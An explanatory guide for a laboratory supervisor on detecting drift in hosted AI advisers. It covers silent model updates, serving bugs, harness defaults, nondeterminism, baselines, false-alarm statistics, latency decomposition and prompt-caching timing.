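# How a supervising researcher can tell when an AI adviser's behaviour has drifted

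## What can change in an AI adviser, and why the supervisor may not be told

Drift in an AI adviser is a change in its behaviour on comparable requests that the person responsible for its use did not make or expect. It can be sudden or gradual, and it can be an improvement. Drift has become a practical problem for research laboratories because scientists and engineers now get calculations, designs, code and judgements of the literature from large language models, which are programs that read text and generate more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of these models run on the provider's computers, so the provider can change a model or the systems around it at any time, while the laboratory sees only the answers.

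Suppose the engineers at a materials laboratory send about 200 requests a week to a hosted model. Some ask for heat-treatment schedules (how hot, for how long, how fast to cool), others for simulation code or a check on a derivation. One senior engineer, the supervisor, is responsible for how the laboratory uses the replies. Some months after she first accepted the advice as sound, a colleague remarks that the schedules have become less detailed and less careful. He may be right, but she cannot inspect the model, and the name on her screen has not changed.

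The adviser her engineers use also includes the software and settings around the model. Some engineers type into a chat window, while others work through a harness, which is software that sits between user and model. A harness adds standing instructions (the system prompt), supplies tools such as a file search or a code interpreter, manages what carries over from earlier in a session, and fills in any setting the engineer left blank. One of those settings is reasoning effort, which governs how much text a model generates to work out an answer before giving it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, lists five levels from "low" to "max". Two engineers who ask the same model the same question at different levels can get noticeably different advice.

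### Where a change can occur

The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A provider can train a model further, or put a new model behind an old name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, a study of what providers disclose about such changes, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. A laboratory that wrote the name into its scripts at the start would have consulted a series of different models without changing its code.

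The serving software and hardware can also change while the weights stay the same. To serve a model, a provider spreads it over many chips, often rounds its numbers to save memory (quantisation), sends each request to one of many servers, and picks each token from a list of probabilities. Mistakes at any of these steps can make the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, then grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. A user who was sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one engineer in a laboratory could have had worse answers for a week while a colleague noticed nothing. Two other bugs affected the choice of tokens, and one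 of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code.

Ordinary service monitoring is a poor way to detect any of this. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that uptime, latency and throughput can all look healthy while the effective model behind a service changes.

The harness can also change while the model stays the same. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API, a harness that the company hosts for its customers (an API is the interface through which a customer's own programs send requests). The default governs compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session when space runs short. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), compaction now runs in the background unless the customer chooses otherwise. OpenAI warned only that this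 may use more tokens, and the change may not have altered any answers. But a laboratory that had never touched the setting got the new behaviour. Defaults for reasoning effort can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change, made in March 2026 to the company's coding tool Claude Code.

Finally, an adviser's behaviour can change within a long session even when nobody has altered any software, because each answer depends on what the session still contains. Suppose an engineer mentions early on that the laboratory's furnace cannot go above 1,100 °C. Three hours later, the harness has compacted the session into a summary that omits the limit, and the adviser returns a schedule with a soak at 1,150 °C. If the engineer opens a fresh session and states the limit again, the adviser may well return a usable schedule. In a passage of its GPT-6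 announcement that 9to5Mac quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction can leave things out.

### Changes that only look like drift

The colleague's complaint could also be accurate without the adviser having changed, for example because the laboratory has begun to ask different questions. Suppose the adviser gets 95% of routine requests right and 80% of unfamiliar ones. In a week with 160 routine and 40 unfamiliar requests, the engineers can expect 8 + 8 = 16 wrong answers. If a new alloy project shifts the mix to 100 of each, they can expect 5 + 20 = 25. That is an increase of more than half, even though the adviser is as accurate on each type of request as before.

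Measurements of the service can mislead in the same way. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied sampled request logs and timings from the last quarter of 2025 for models that several companies host. Input and output lengths differed between applications, and they caution that averages over all kinds of task can hide how a service performs on each. A comparison between spring and autumn is therefore informative to the supervisor only if it matches schedules with similar schedules and code with similar code.

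A change in the person judging can also look like drift. After half a year, the supervisor knows where the adviser tends to make mistakes and checks those places first. The same answer that impressed her in the spring may now seem only adequate because her standard has risen. The standard changes more abruptly when a stricter colleague takes over the reviewing.

### Three questions to keep apart

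It helps to split the colleague's remark into three questions that people tend to treat as one: has anything changed, is the advice worse, and what caused it? Answering one does not answer the others.

A real change can leave the advice as good as before, or improve it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at interpreting pictures. It did not change the models' names. A laboratory that used either model to read micrographs would have seen its results shift, most likely for the better. OpenAI advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations, which was sensible even after an improvement, because a correction factor tuned to the faulty readings would now be wrong.

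Conversely, the laboratory can receive more bad advice when nothing in the adviser has changed, as in the arithmetic above.

The questions also call for different evidence. To tell whether the output has shifted, the supervisor can send one fixed request many times and compare this month's answers with last month's. To tell whether the new answers are worse, she needs problems whose correct answers she already knows. Neither method identifies the cause. To find it, she has to vary one layer at a time, for instance by sending the same request with and without the harness, or in a fresh session and an old one. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. She can restart a crowded session or reset a changed default, but if the fault is in the provider's servers, she can do little except report it and use something else for a while.

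### What a model's name guarantees

One simple precaution is to request the model by a snapshot rather than an alias. A snapshot is an identifier, traditionally containing a date, that is meant to name one fixed model. An alias is a name whose underlying model the provider may replace. For example, OpenAI uses the alias `chat-latest` for the model currently in ChatGPT, and it announced five successive snapshots behind that alias between early May and early October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. The 28 May snapshot coincided with an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name. OpenAI (2026) announced that update in its release notes for both ChatGPT and the API.

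A model's name may not show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that snapshots let a customer "lock in a specific version of the model", but lists only one undated name. Google says its stable models "usually don't change", while its "latest" aliases move with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. In a laboratory, that email may go to whoever opened the account, who may not be the supervisor.

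Even a true snapshot does not fix everything that affects an adviser's behaviour. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay constant, but adds that the request router, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers) and the sampling logic can all change. If a previously stable identifier starts to behave differently, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation. Snapshots also expire. According to a deprecation notice that a developer relayed in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI will shut down several dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. Pinning a snapshot therefore gives the laboratory relative stability only until the snapshot is shut down, and the laboratory must then switch to another model.

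### What providers disclose

All the changes in the previous paragraphs came with some public notice, though a supervisor who does not read changelogs would still experience them as drift. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without corresponding public disclosure. An unannounced revision of a safety classifier or of the routing also counts under their definition, even if the weights do not change.

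The researchers built the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out how much providers disclose. It covers nine providers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other developers' models, including Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI. It has 29 questions for the providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policy and the link between safety evaluations and particular versions, and four separate questions for the hosts. One rater scored everything from public documentation and ordinary API access, and tied each score to a dated passage of evidence. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the providers. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

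The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. The individual items tell a supervisor more than the average does:

| What the provider offers the public | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
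| A central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match the model served to its published evaluation | 0 |

Providers announce launches and prices fairly reliably in their changelogs, but only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of an existing version. Engineers who use a chat window have even less information, because none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

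The last row shows zero even though most of these companies publish serious evaluations. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. An API customer can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report does not specify which snapshot produced the results, so she cannot tell whether they describe the model she is using. Anthropic came closest, since it names the snapshot it tested, but an outsider still has to take the company's word that the API serves that snapshot. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so a customer who noted the code in March can check in June that the deployed version is exactly the same.

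The natural response for a laboratory is to run its own tests, but the provider's terms of service may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses about competing products. Those clauses are probably not aimed at a materials laboratory that privately checks its own adviser, but they might apply if it published the results.

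The scorecard measures disclosure, and the researchers state that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. The score also doesn't show how often a provider changes its models, since even one with excellent documentation may change them every week. A single rater scored the companies at one point in time, so small differences between them should carry little weight in choosing a supplier. Finding out how often hosted models change requires measuring them directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in just over four months of hourly checks on 189 services.

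Better disclosure would also do little about faults the provider has not yet discovered. Anthropic did not know about the first of its 2025 bugs when it began on 5 August. Users started to complain within days, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. It published its account on 17 September, six weeks after the first requests were misrouted.

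## Setting a baseline before anything goes wrong

A baseline is a set of measurements, including how much they normally vary, from a period when the supervisor accepts the adviser as sound. She has to collect it in advance. When a colleague in the materials laboratory says the heat-treatment schedules have become less careful, she can compare them with last spring's only if somebody kept a record. She should first pin the model version, then log every request, set up a second model that never changes, choose a few signals, and measure them for some weeks before turning on any alarms.

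### Pin the model and log every request

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that calls language models, includes calling a model by an alias without a fixed version. It recommends specifying an immutable identifier and recording it with the other details of each run. The supervisor should also put that version's shutdown date in a calendar. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after the model had stopped responding. The share was higher where providers gave less notice.

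Pinning a model version does not guarantee stable behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the test a year later. By then the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access path Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under its old identifier, but the extra money it awarded to graduates of elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

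The log should therefore record more than the model's name. At 200 requests a week, it will grow by about 10,000 rows a year. A spreadsheet can hold that many, but a script should add them.

| What to log for each request | What it helps to check later |
|---|---|
| Time sent and time of the complete reply, in UTC | Whether a change began on a particular date |
| Model identifier requested, and identifier returned | Whether an alias moved |
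| System fingerprint, if the interface returns one (a code for the provider's server configuration) | Whether the serving setup changed |
| Route: the provider's own interface or a cloud platform | Whether two engineers really used the same service |
| Harness and its version | Whether the surrounding software changed |
| Settings sent, with "default" where the engineer left one blank | Whether a default may have moved |
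| Tokens in, tokens out, and reasoning tokens where reported | Whether answers or reasoning became shorter |
| Type of task, and whether the session was fresh | Whether the comparison is like with like |

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) contains a short example of such a record. It lists the requested and returned identifiers, the host, the extra parameters and the times for a few minutes of calls on 1 September 2026, and marks the providers' undisclosed default settings as "unknown". The log cannot show which snapshot answered a request for `mistral-large-latest`, because the response carried the same identifier. It also cannot show how requests were routed internally, because none of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses this.

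The rows for route and harness are easy to leave out, but either can change which model is running. According to Anthropic, the alias `opus` in Claude Code selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's, and earlier versions of the tool resolve aliases differently.

The route used to access a model can affect its answers, even when the model is nominally the same. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) repeatedly sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes. Every prompt asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. In five runs on one day, Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its wording on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own interface, but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock. Its verdict varied on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on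 none through Bedrock, a gap that could be chance. Suzuki detected no such difference between routes for the other six models.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. The probability of token *i* with score *z* is

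P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model is about to write the length of a furnace soak, and "two" hours scores one point higher than "three". If no other token is in contention, it will write "two" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance that it writes "two" approaches 100%.

Many hosted models no longer let researchers set the temperature to zero to try to get repeatable answers. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen deployments (combinations of model and route) rejected the setting, and four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an account of language models taking a graduate economics exam, quotes similar documentation for DeepSeek's reasoning model.

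Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets different results for 1000 + 4 + 4 depending on the order of addition. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, does the same again with the second 4, and ends with 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

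*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the varying order to batch size, not to a chip's parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times, as many engineers had assumed. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the standard routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. If the server receives exactly the same group of requests twice, it will normally compute exactly the same results. But the answer to a single request can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

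To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

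In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) later examined token probabilities in four open-weight models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, so wording is most likely to change where the model was already undecided. These changes can also be intermittent. In one demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt run in a batch of 8 produced a different answer from token 58 onwards, but in batches of 32 and 128 it produced the same answer as when run alone.

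These differences can affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of up to 9%. The variation almost disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

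Suzuki's results on commercial services are the most directly useful to a supervisor because they include both kinds of variation. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one verdict over two days of identical requests. Through OpenAI's own interface, GPT-6 Astra varied its verdict within a day on 6 of the 70 prompts, the passages it cited on 11, and its exact wording on all 70, so an alarm that fires whenever the text changes would go off constantly. When Suzuki turned the reasoning down, the number of prompts with a changed verdict rose in seven of the eight deployments where this was possible.

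A baseline has to span many days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs within a day, but on one or two prompts, depending on the route, its verdict changed on the second day. A supervisor who had tested it for a single afternoon would have concluded that its verdicts never changed.

### Keep a frozen reference

A frozen reference is a model whose weights and settings the laboratory keeps fixed so that it can serve as a control. In practice it will be an open-weight model, which anybody can download, running on the laboratory's own machine. If the adviser and the reference both score worse on the same test in the same week, the likely explanation is the test, the marking or the laboratory's own software. If only the adviser scores worse, the supervisor has reason to investigate the adviser. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models,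 repeats its experiment on an open-weight model for much the same reason, to separate a provider's quirks from a real effect. It also compares methods that were run on the same day, which is a practice worth copying.

Suzuki's study suggests that modest equipment can be enough. A 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, running on one workstation graphics card, produced 700 outputs over two days with no inconsistencies between repeated runs. This required the order-preserving routines described above. With those switched off and eight senders working at once, the full text varied on 58 of 70 prompts. Switching them on made the run take 18% longer, which hardly matters for a model that only has to answer a set of test questions.

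Besides freezing the weights, the laboratory should fix and record the model of graphics card and the scheduling settings of the serving software, because Suzuki's outputs changed when either did. If it replaces the card, it should measure the reference again. The reference can be weaker than the adviser, but it must get some test questions right and some wrong, since a model that fails every question can't score lower when the test becomes harder. The laboratory can also compare the reference's answers blind with the adviser's.

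### Choose the signals and measure them

The supervisor can now decide which metrics to watch. Likely candidates are response time, answer length, the distribution of replies to a fixed probe, scores on problems with known answers, and the share of schedules that engineers send back. If she splits these by task and by harness, she will soon have twenty metrics.

She should record the readings for some weeks without alarms, on the same schedule she intends to keep. The period should include busy and quiet hours, weekends, and the laboratory's usual range of work. The readings will vary, but variation around a steady average is compatible with a stable service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows this for GPT-4.1. When the researchers sent it the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities in its replies fluctuated around their averages.

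During these weeks an engineer also needs to check a sample of the advice against known results, because otherwise the baseline may include a fault. For example, a laboratory that took its baseline from Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, while Anthropic's servers were misrouting some requests, could have recorded degraded answers as normal.

### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose the supervisor checks 20 metrics once a day for 90 days, which makes 1,800 tests. If each alarm is set at the 5% level, so that it fires on the most unusual 5% of normal readings, she can expect 0.05 × 1,800 = 90 false alarms even when nothing has changed. That is an average of one a day, and people will soon ignore alarms that frequent.

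To expect only one false alarm per quarter, she needs a significance level of 1/1,800, or about 0.056%. If the daily readings follow a bell curve, this moves the alarm limit from 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average to about 3.45. Even then, if the tests are independent, about 63% of uneventful quarters will contain at least one false alarm. If the metrics tend to move together, the expected number stays the same but the alarms come in clusters.

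The stricter limit costs her some real changes. The following figures are for a lasting shift in one metric, assuming that its daily scatter stays the same and that one day's reading does not affect the next:

| Size of the shift | Chance of an alarm each day, 5% level | Chance of an alarm each day, 0.056% level | Average wait, 5% level | Average wait, 0.056% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 17% | 0.7% | 6 days | 140 days |
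| 2 standard deviations | 52% | 7% | 2 days | 14 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 85% | 33% | 1 day | 3 days |

A shift of two standard deviations can be serious. In the laboratory's ordinary week, 16 of 200 answers are wrong, or about 3 of 40 each working day. If engineers checked every answer and the error rate doubled, the daily count would rise by roughly two standard deviations, though counts this small follow a bell curve only approximately. With the strict limit, the supervisor might then wait about two weeks for an alarm.

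She can recover some of this sensitivity by attaching alarms to fewer metrics. With five instead of twenty, she can set the limit at 3.06 standard deviations and still expect one false alarm a quarter, and the daily chance of catching the two-deviation shift doubles to about 14%. But with fewer metrics she may miss a decline that affects only some tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes checks for organisations that build on hosted models, found in a small trial that an overall average can hide a decline in one category of task. A reasonable compromise is to log all twenty metrics, attach alarms to the five where a shift would change what the laboratory does, and consult the other fifteen when an alarm fires.

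Weekly averages help more with lasting changes. Checking 20 metrics for 13 weeks makes 260 tests, so the limit falls to 2.89 standard deviations, while averaging seven daily readings reduces the scatter by a factor of about 2.6. A lasting shift of two daily standard deviations would then trigger an alarm in its first full week about 99% of the time. But averaging dilutes brief faults. A one-day fault that moves a metric by four daily standard deviations has a 71% chance of triggering an alarm with daily checks at the strict limit, but only an 8% chance with weekly averages. Control charts offer more refined ways to combine evidence across days.

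For signals she can measure again on demand, such as a fixed probe, the supervisor can also require a second reading before she raises an alarm. If the first reading has to pass a 1-in-30 limit and the repeat has to pass the same limit in the same direction, she can again expect one false alarm a quarter. The daily chance of catching the two-deviation shift rises from 7% to about 20%, but she has to take about 60 repeat measurements a quarter. The two readings must be independent for this to work, so she should leave a few hours between them.

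These figures all assume she knows the normal scatter, which is the main reason to measure for weeks first. An estimate of the standard deviation from 30 daily readings is typically off by about 13%. If hers is too low by that much, the limit she believes is 3.45 is really 3.0, and she should expect about five false alarms a quarter instead of one. With 60 readings, a typical underestimate would lead to about three. *Test Before You Deploy* lists threshold calibration among its open problems, and the supervisor should expect to adjust her limit after the first quarter.

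### What others ask of users

Some researchers want records of this kind to be a condition of publication. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* asks the International Conference on Machine Learning to require a "drift-audit artifact" from any paper whose main claims depend materially on a hosted model. The artifact would contain a few probes for properties that should not change (such as the output's required format or the model's refusal of a certain request), machine-readable details of the original run, and a script that lets others repeat the probes later at limited cost. The paper predicts that results would replicate more reliably and that researchers would find the cause of a failed replication sooner.

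The proposal takes little effort, but it has weaknesses. The script is useless once the provider retires the model, which happened to two of Facchini's four models within a year. A reply in the right format can still contain a wrong number. Because identical requests get different answers anyway, a later mismatch is hard to interpret unless the original researchers also recorded the normal variation. According to the paper, such reporting would be more reliable if providers supplied behavioural version numbers and machine-readable changelogs. The artifact is still worth having for a laboratory, since most of its contents are already in the log.

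The law requires little of a laboratory like the one in the example. Facchini notes that the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems and continued monitoring once they are on the market, and that these duties apply to whole systems rather than to particular models. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to monitor their operation. The start date for those duties has since moved, so a laboratory in doubt should check the current text. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and the safety components of certain regulated products, but would not normally cover advice to a trained engineer on heat treatment. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though a general-purpose commercial model probably does not qualify just because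 scientists use it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys the problem but does not set rules. The institute held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for it. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. A laboratory baseline mainly serves two of them: whether a system continues to work as intended, and whether the service stays consistent. They describe best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage, and they leave open who should monitor and how often.

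Some industries have firmer requirements. Suzuki notes that the international standard ISO 13485 and the US regulation that incorporates it require medical-device makers to validate the software in their quality management systems for its intended use, and again when it changes. If the materials laboratory worked on implant alloys and the adviser became part of such a system, the supervisor would need repeated runs from before and after each change, because a single altered answer could be ordinary variation.

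## Response latency: what timing can and cannot show

Response time is the easiest signal for the supervisor to collect. Her log already shows when each request was sent and when its reply was complete, so she can see if answers now arrive in half the time. Finding out why is harder, because several unrelated changes can speed up or delay a reply by the same amount.

### What a response time consists of

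Because a model writes its reply one token at a time, the response time splits into the wait for the first token and the gaps between the tokens that follow:

total time = time to first token + sum of the gaps ≈ time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second)

The wait for the first token grows when requests are queueing for the provider's servers and when the prompt is long. It shrinks when the provider can reuse work from an earlier prompt that began the same way (prompt caching). The gaps between tokens depend mostly on the model's size and design, the chips it runs on, and how many other requests share those chips. Reasoning effort changes how many tokens the model writes, but normally doesn't affect the first wait or the gaps. The network delays the first token and can make later ones arrive unevenly.

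Suppose the materials laboratory's adviser takes 0.8 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 60 tokens a second. If it generates 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer to a heat-treatment question, the reply takes 0.8 + 2,000/60 = 34.1 seconds. If the reasoning falls to 500 tokens, the reply takes 17.5 seconds. The engineers will probably be pleased with the faster replies, although the adviser now does only a third as much reasoning. Anthropic made this trade in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to cut latency.

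A halved response time does not prove that the adviser is reasoning less, however:

| What happened | First token | Tokens per second | Reasoning + answer tokens | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 s | 60 | 1,500 + 500 | 34.1 s |
| The model reasons less | 0.8 s | 60 | 500 + 500 | 17.5 s |
| Tokens come twice as fast (newer chips, or a smaller model) | 0.8 s | 120 | 1,500 + 500 | 17.5 s |
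| Requests wait in a queue | 5.8 s | 60 | 1,500 + 500 | 39.1 s |
| Answers become longer | 0.8 s | 60 | 1,500 + 800 | 39.1 s |

The supervisor needs the components and the token counts, because from the total alone she could not tell the second row from the third, or the fourth from the fifth.

Hidden reasoning makes it easy to mismeasure time to first token. If the provider does not display the reasoning, the first visible word appears after 0.8 + 1,500/60 = 25.8 seconds in the baseline case, and after 9.1 seconds when the reasoning falls to 500 tokens. A script that timed the first visible word would therefore record a large improvement in time to first token when the true figure had not changed. Reported token counts usually reveal the mistake. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) put one-word questions to 165 models and found flagship chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens for a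 single visible word while showing no reasoning.

### A timing test for the laboratory

The engineers' ordinary requests differ too much in length to make a good timing test. The supervisor should instead have a script send fixed prompts at fixed hours. Three prompts are enough to separate the components.

The first prompt should be a short question with a one-word answer, at the lowest reasoning setting, so that nearly all the time is the wait for the first token. The second should ask the adviser to copy out a 500-word passage, which fixes the output length and so isolates the token rate. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared the speed of six models in the same way, by having them repeat identical text. The third should be a typical heat-treatment question at the laboratory's usual settings, to show how many tokens the adviser uses for reasoning.

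Besides the times and token counts already in the log, the script should record when the first piece of the reply arrived, when the first visible word arrived, and any retries. If the software repeats a failed request without reporting it, the total time includes the failed attempt and the pause before the next one. Some services also return their own processing time, which excludes network delay. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found such timings in more than half of the services they tested, often in undocumented fields of the response headers.

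Queues vary with the time of day, so the supervisor should compare readings taken at the same hour. She should use medians, since a few very slow replies can greatly raise an average. The alarm limits in the previous section assumed a bell curve, which response times seldom follow because they have a minimum but no maximum short of a timeout. She can take logarithms of the times before calculating the limits, or set the limit at a high percentile of her baseline readings.

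The researcher should also record the spread of the readings, commonly measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and plot the readings in a histogram. Suppose the provider starts sending a fifth of requests to servers that produce 90 tokens a second instead of 60. The median stays near 60 and the mean rises only to 66, but the histogram has two peaks. With ten readings a day, there is an 11% chance that none of a day's readings comes from the faster servers, so she should plot a week at a time. Two peaks suggest that her requests are being handled in at least two ways, which could mean two models or merely two kinds of chip. She can then check whether the answers in the fast group are any worse than the others.

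Finally, the script needs a control endpoint, a second destination that it times in the same few minutes. The frozen reference is unsuitable because its replies never cross the internet. One control is to request the list of available models from the adviser's provider, which doesn't involve running a model. Another is to send a short question to a different company's small model. If everything slows down together, the fault is probably in the laboratory's own connection. If the adviser and the model list slow down but the other company's model does not, the more likely cause is the route to the adviser's provider or the provider's front end. If only the adviser slows down, the supervisor has reason to investigate the model service.

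### Prompt caching

Caching can change the time to first token even when the model stays the same. Providers store some of the intermediate results computed from a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text.

Gu and colleagues tested whether customers could detect prompt caching from response times. In September and October 2024, they sent 17 providers prompts made of 5,000 random letters. They limited each reply to one token, so that the whole response time was the time to first token. (Bruckner found that several services now reject limits below 16 tokens.) For each service, they timed 250 replies to new prompts and 250 replies to prompts they had already sent, then tested whether the second group was faster. At a significance level of one in a hundred million, they detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7 of those 8, one customer's prompt could speed up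 the reply to another customer, which could reveal what other people had asked. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

The timing difference was clear between groups of replies but less reliable for any single reply. When Gu and colleagues used response times to pick out cached prompts, their average precision was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The difference was strong for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and disappeared as prompts became very short. They found no timing difference in DeepSeek's service, even though it reported cache hits.

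A laboratory can easily slow its adviser's responses by accident. Suppose its harness puts 10,000 tokens of standing instructions before every request, and the provider normally has them cached. If an update to the harness inserts the current time on the first line, prompts no longer begin the same way, so every request misses the cache and the first token arrives later. A week with few requests can have the same effect, because providers keep cached prompts only for a limited time.

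If the script repeats a fixed prompt every few minutes, it can skew the timing test, because the prompt may be answered from a warm cache. To avoid this, the supervisor can leave at least two hours between repeats, or begin each long prompt with a random number of constant length. The number prevents a cache hit, which requires the opening text to match.

In principle, caching doesn't affect the quality of the advice, because the server reuses results it would otherwise recompute. Gu and colleagues found one small exception, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. When the prompt was cached, the numbers it returned differed by between one part in 100,000 and one part in 10,000. The researchers suspect that the provider stored the cached results at lower precision, which would make caching another source of the rounding differences described earlier.

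### Can timing identify the model?

The gaps between tokens are more informative about the model, because a larger model generally does more arithmetic for each token. Alhazbi and colleagues ran 16 open-weight models, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters took 3.1 milliseconds per token on average, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion took 9.9. The hardware mattered even more, as the models needed 20 to 140 milliseconds per token on the same computer's ordinary processor.

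A provider that replaced a large model with a much smaller one on the same chips would therefore probably raise the token rate, and the copying prompt would show it. But models of similar size can be almost equally fast. Llama 2 and Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter models from different companies, differed by only 1.5% (6.20 and 6.29 milliseconds). Replacing one with the other would be very hard to detect by speed.

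Timing is even weaker evidence when the provider fine-tunes an existing model. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but usually not their number or arrangement, so the server does the same arithmetic for each token. The advice could change a great deal while the token rate stayed the same. Alhazbi and colleagues did not compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Their closest pair was Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, which each have 3.8 billion parameters. The two averaged 4.2 and 4.4 milliseconds per token, and the classifier tended to confuse them. Fine-tuning may also make replies longer or shorter, which changes the total time, but the supervisor will see that more directly in the token counts.

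Distance also makes timing harder to interpret. When Alhazbi and colleagues put the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average gap between token arrivals rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, which for each model was 13 to 21 times the gap measured on the server. Since the increase was so similar for fast and slow models, the connection was probably delivering tokens in bundles. If so, individual gaps measured over the internet are of little use, but dividing the number of tokens by the time from first to last still gives a reasonable rate.

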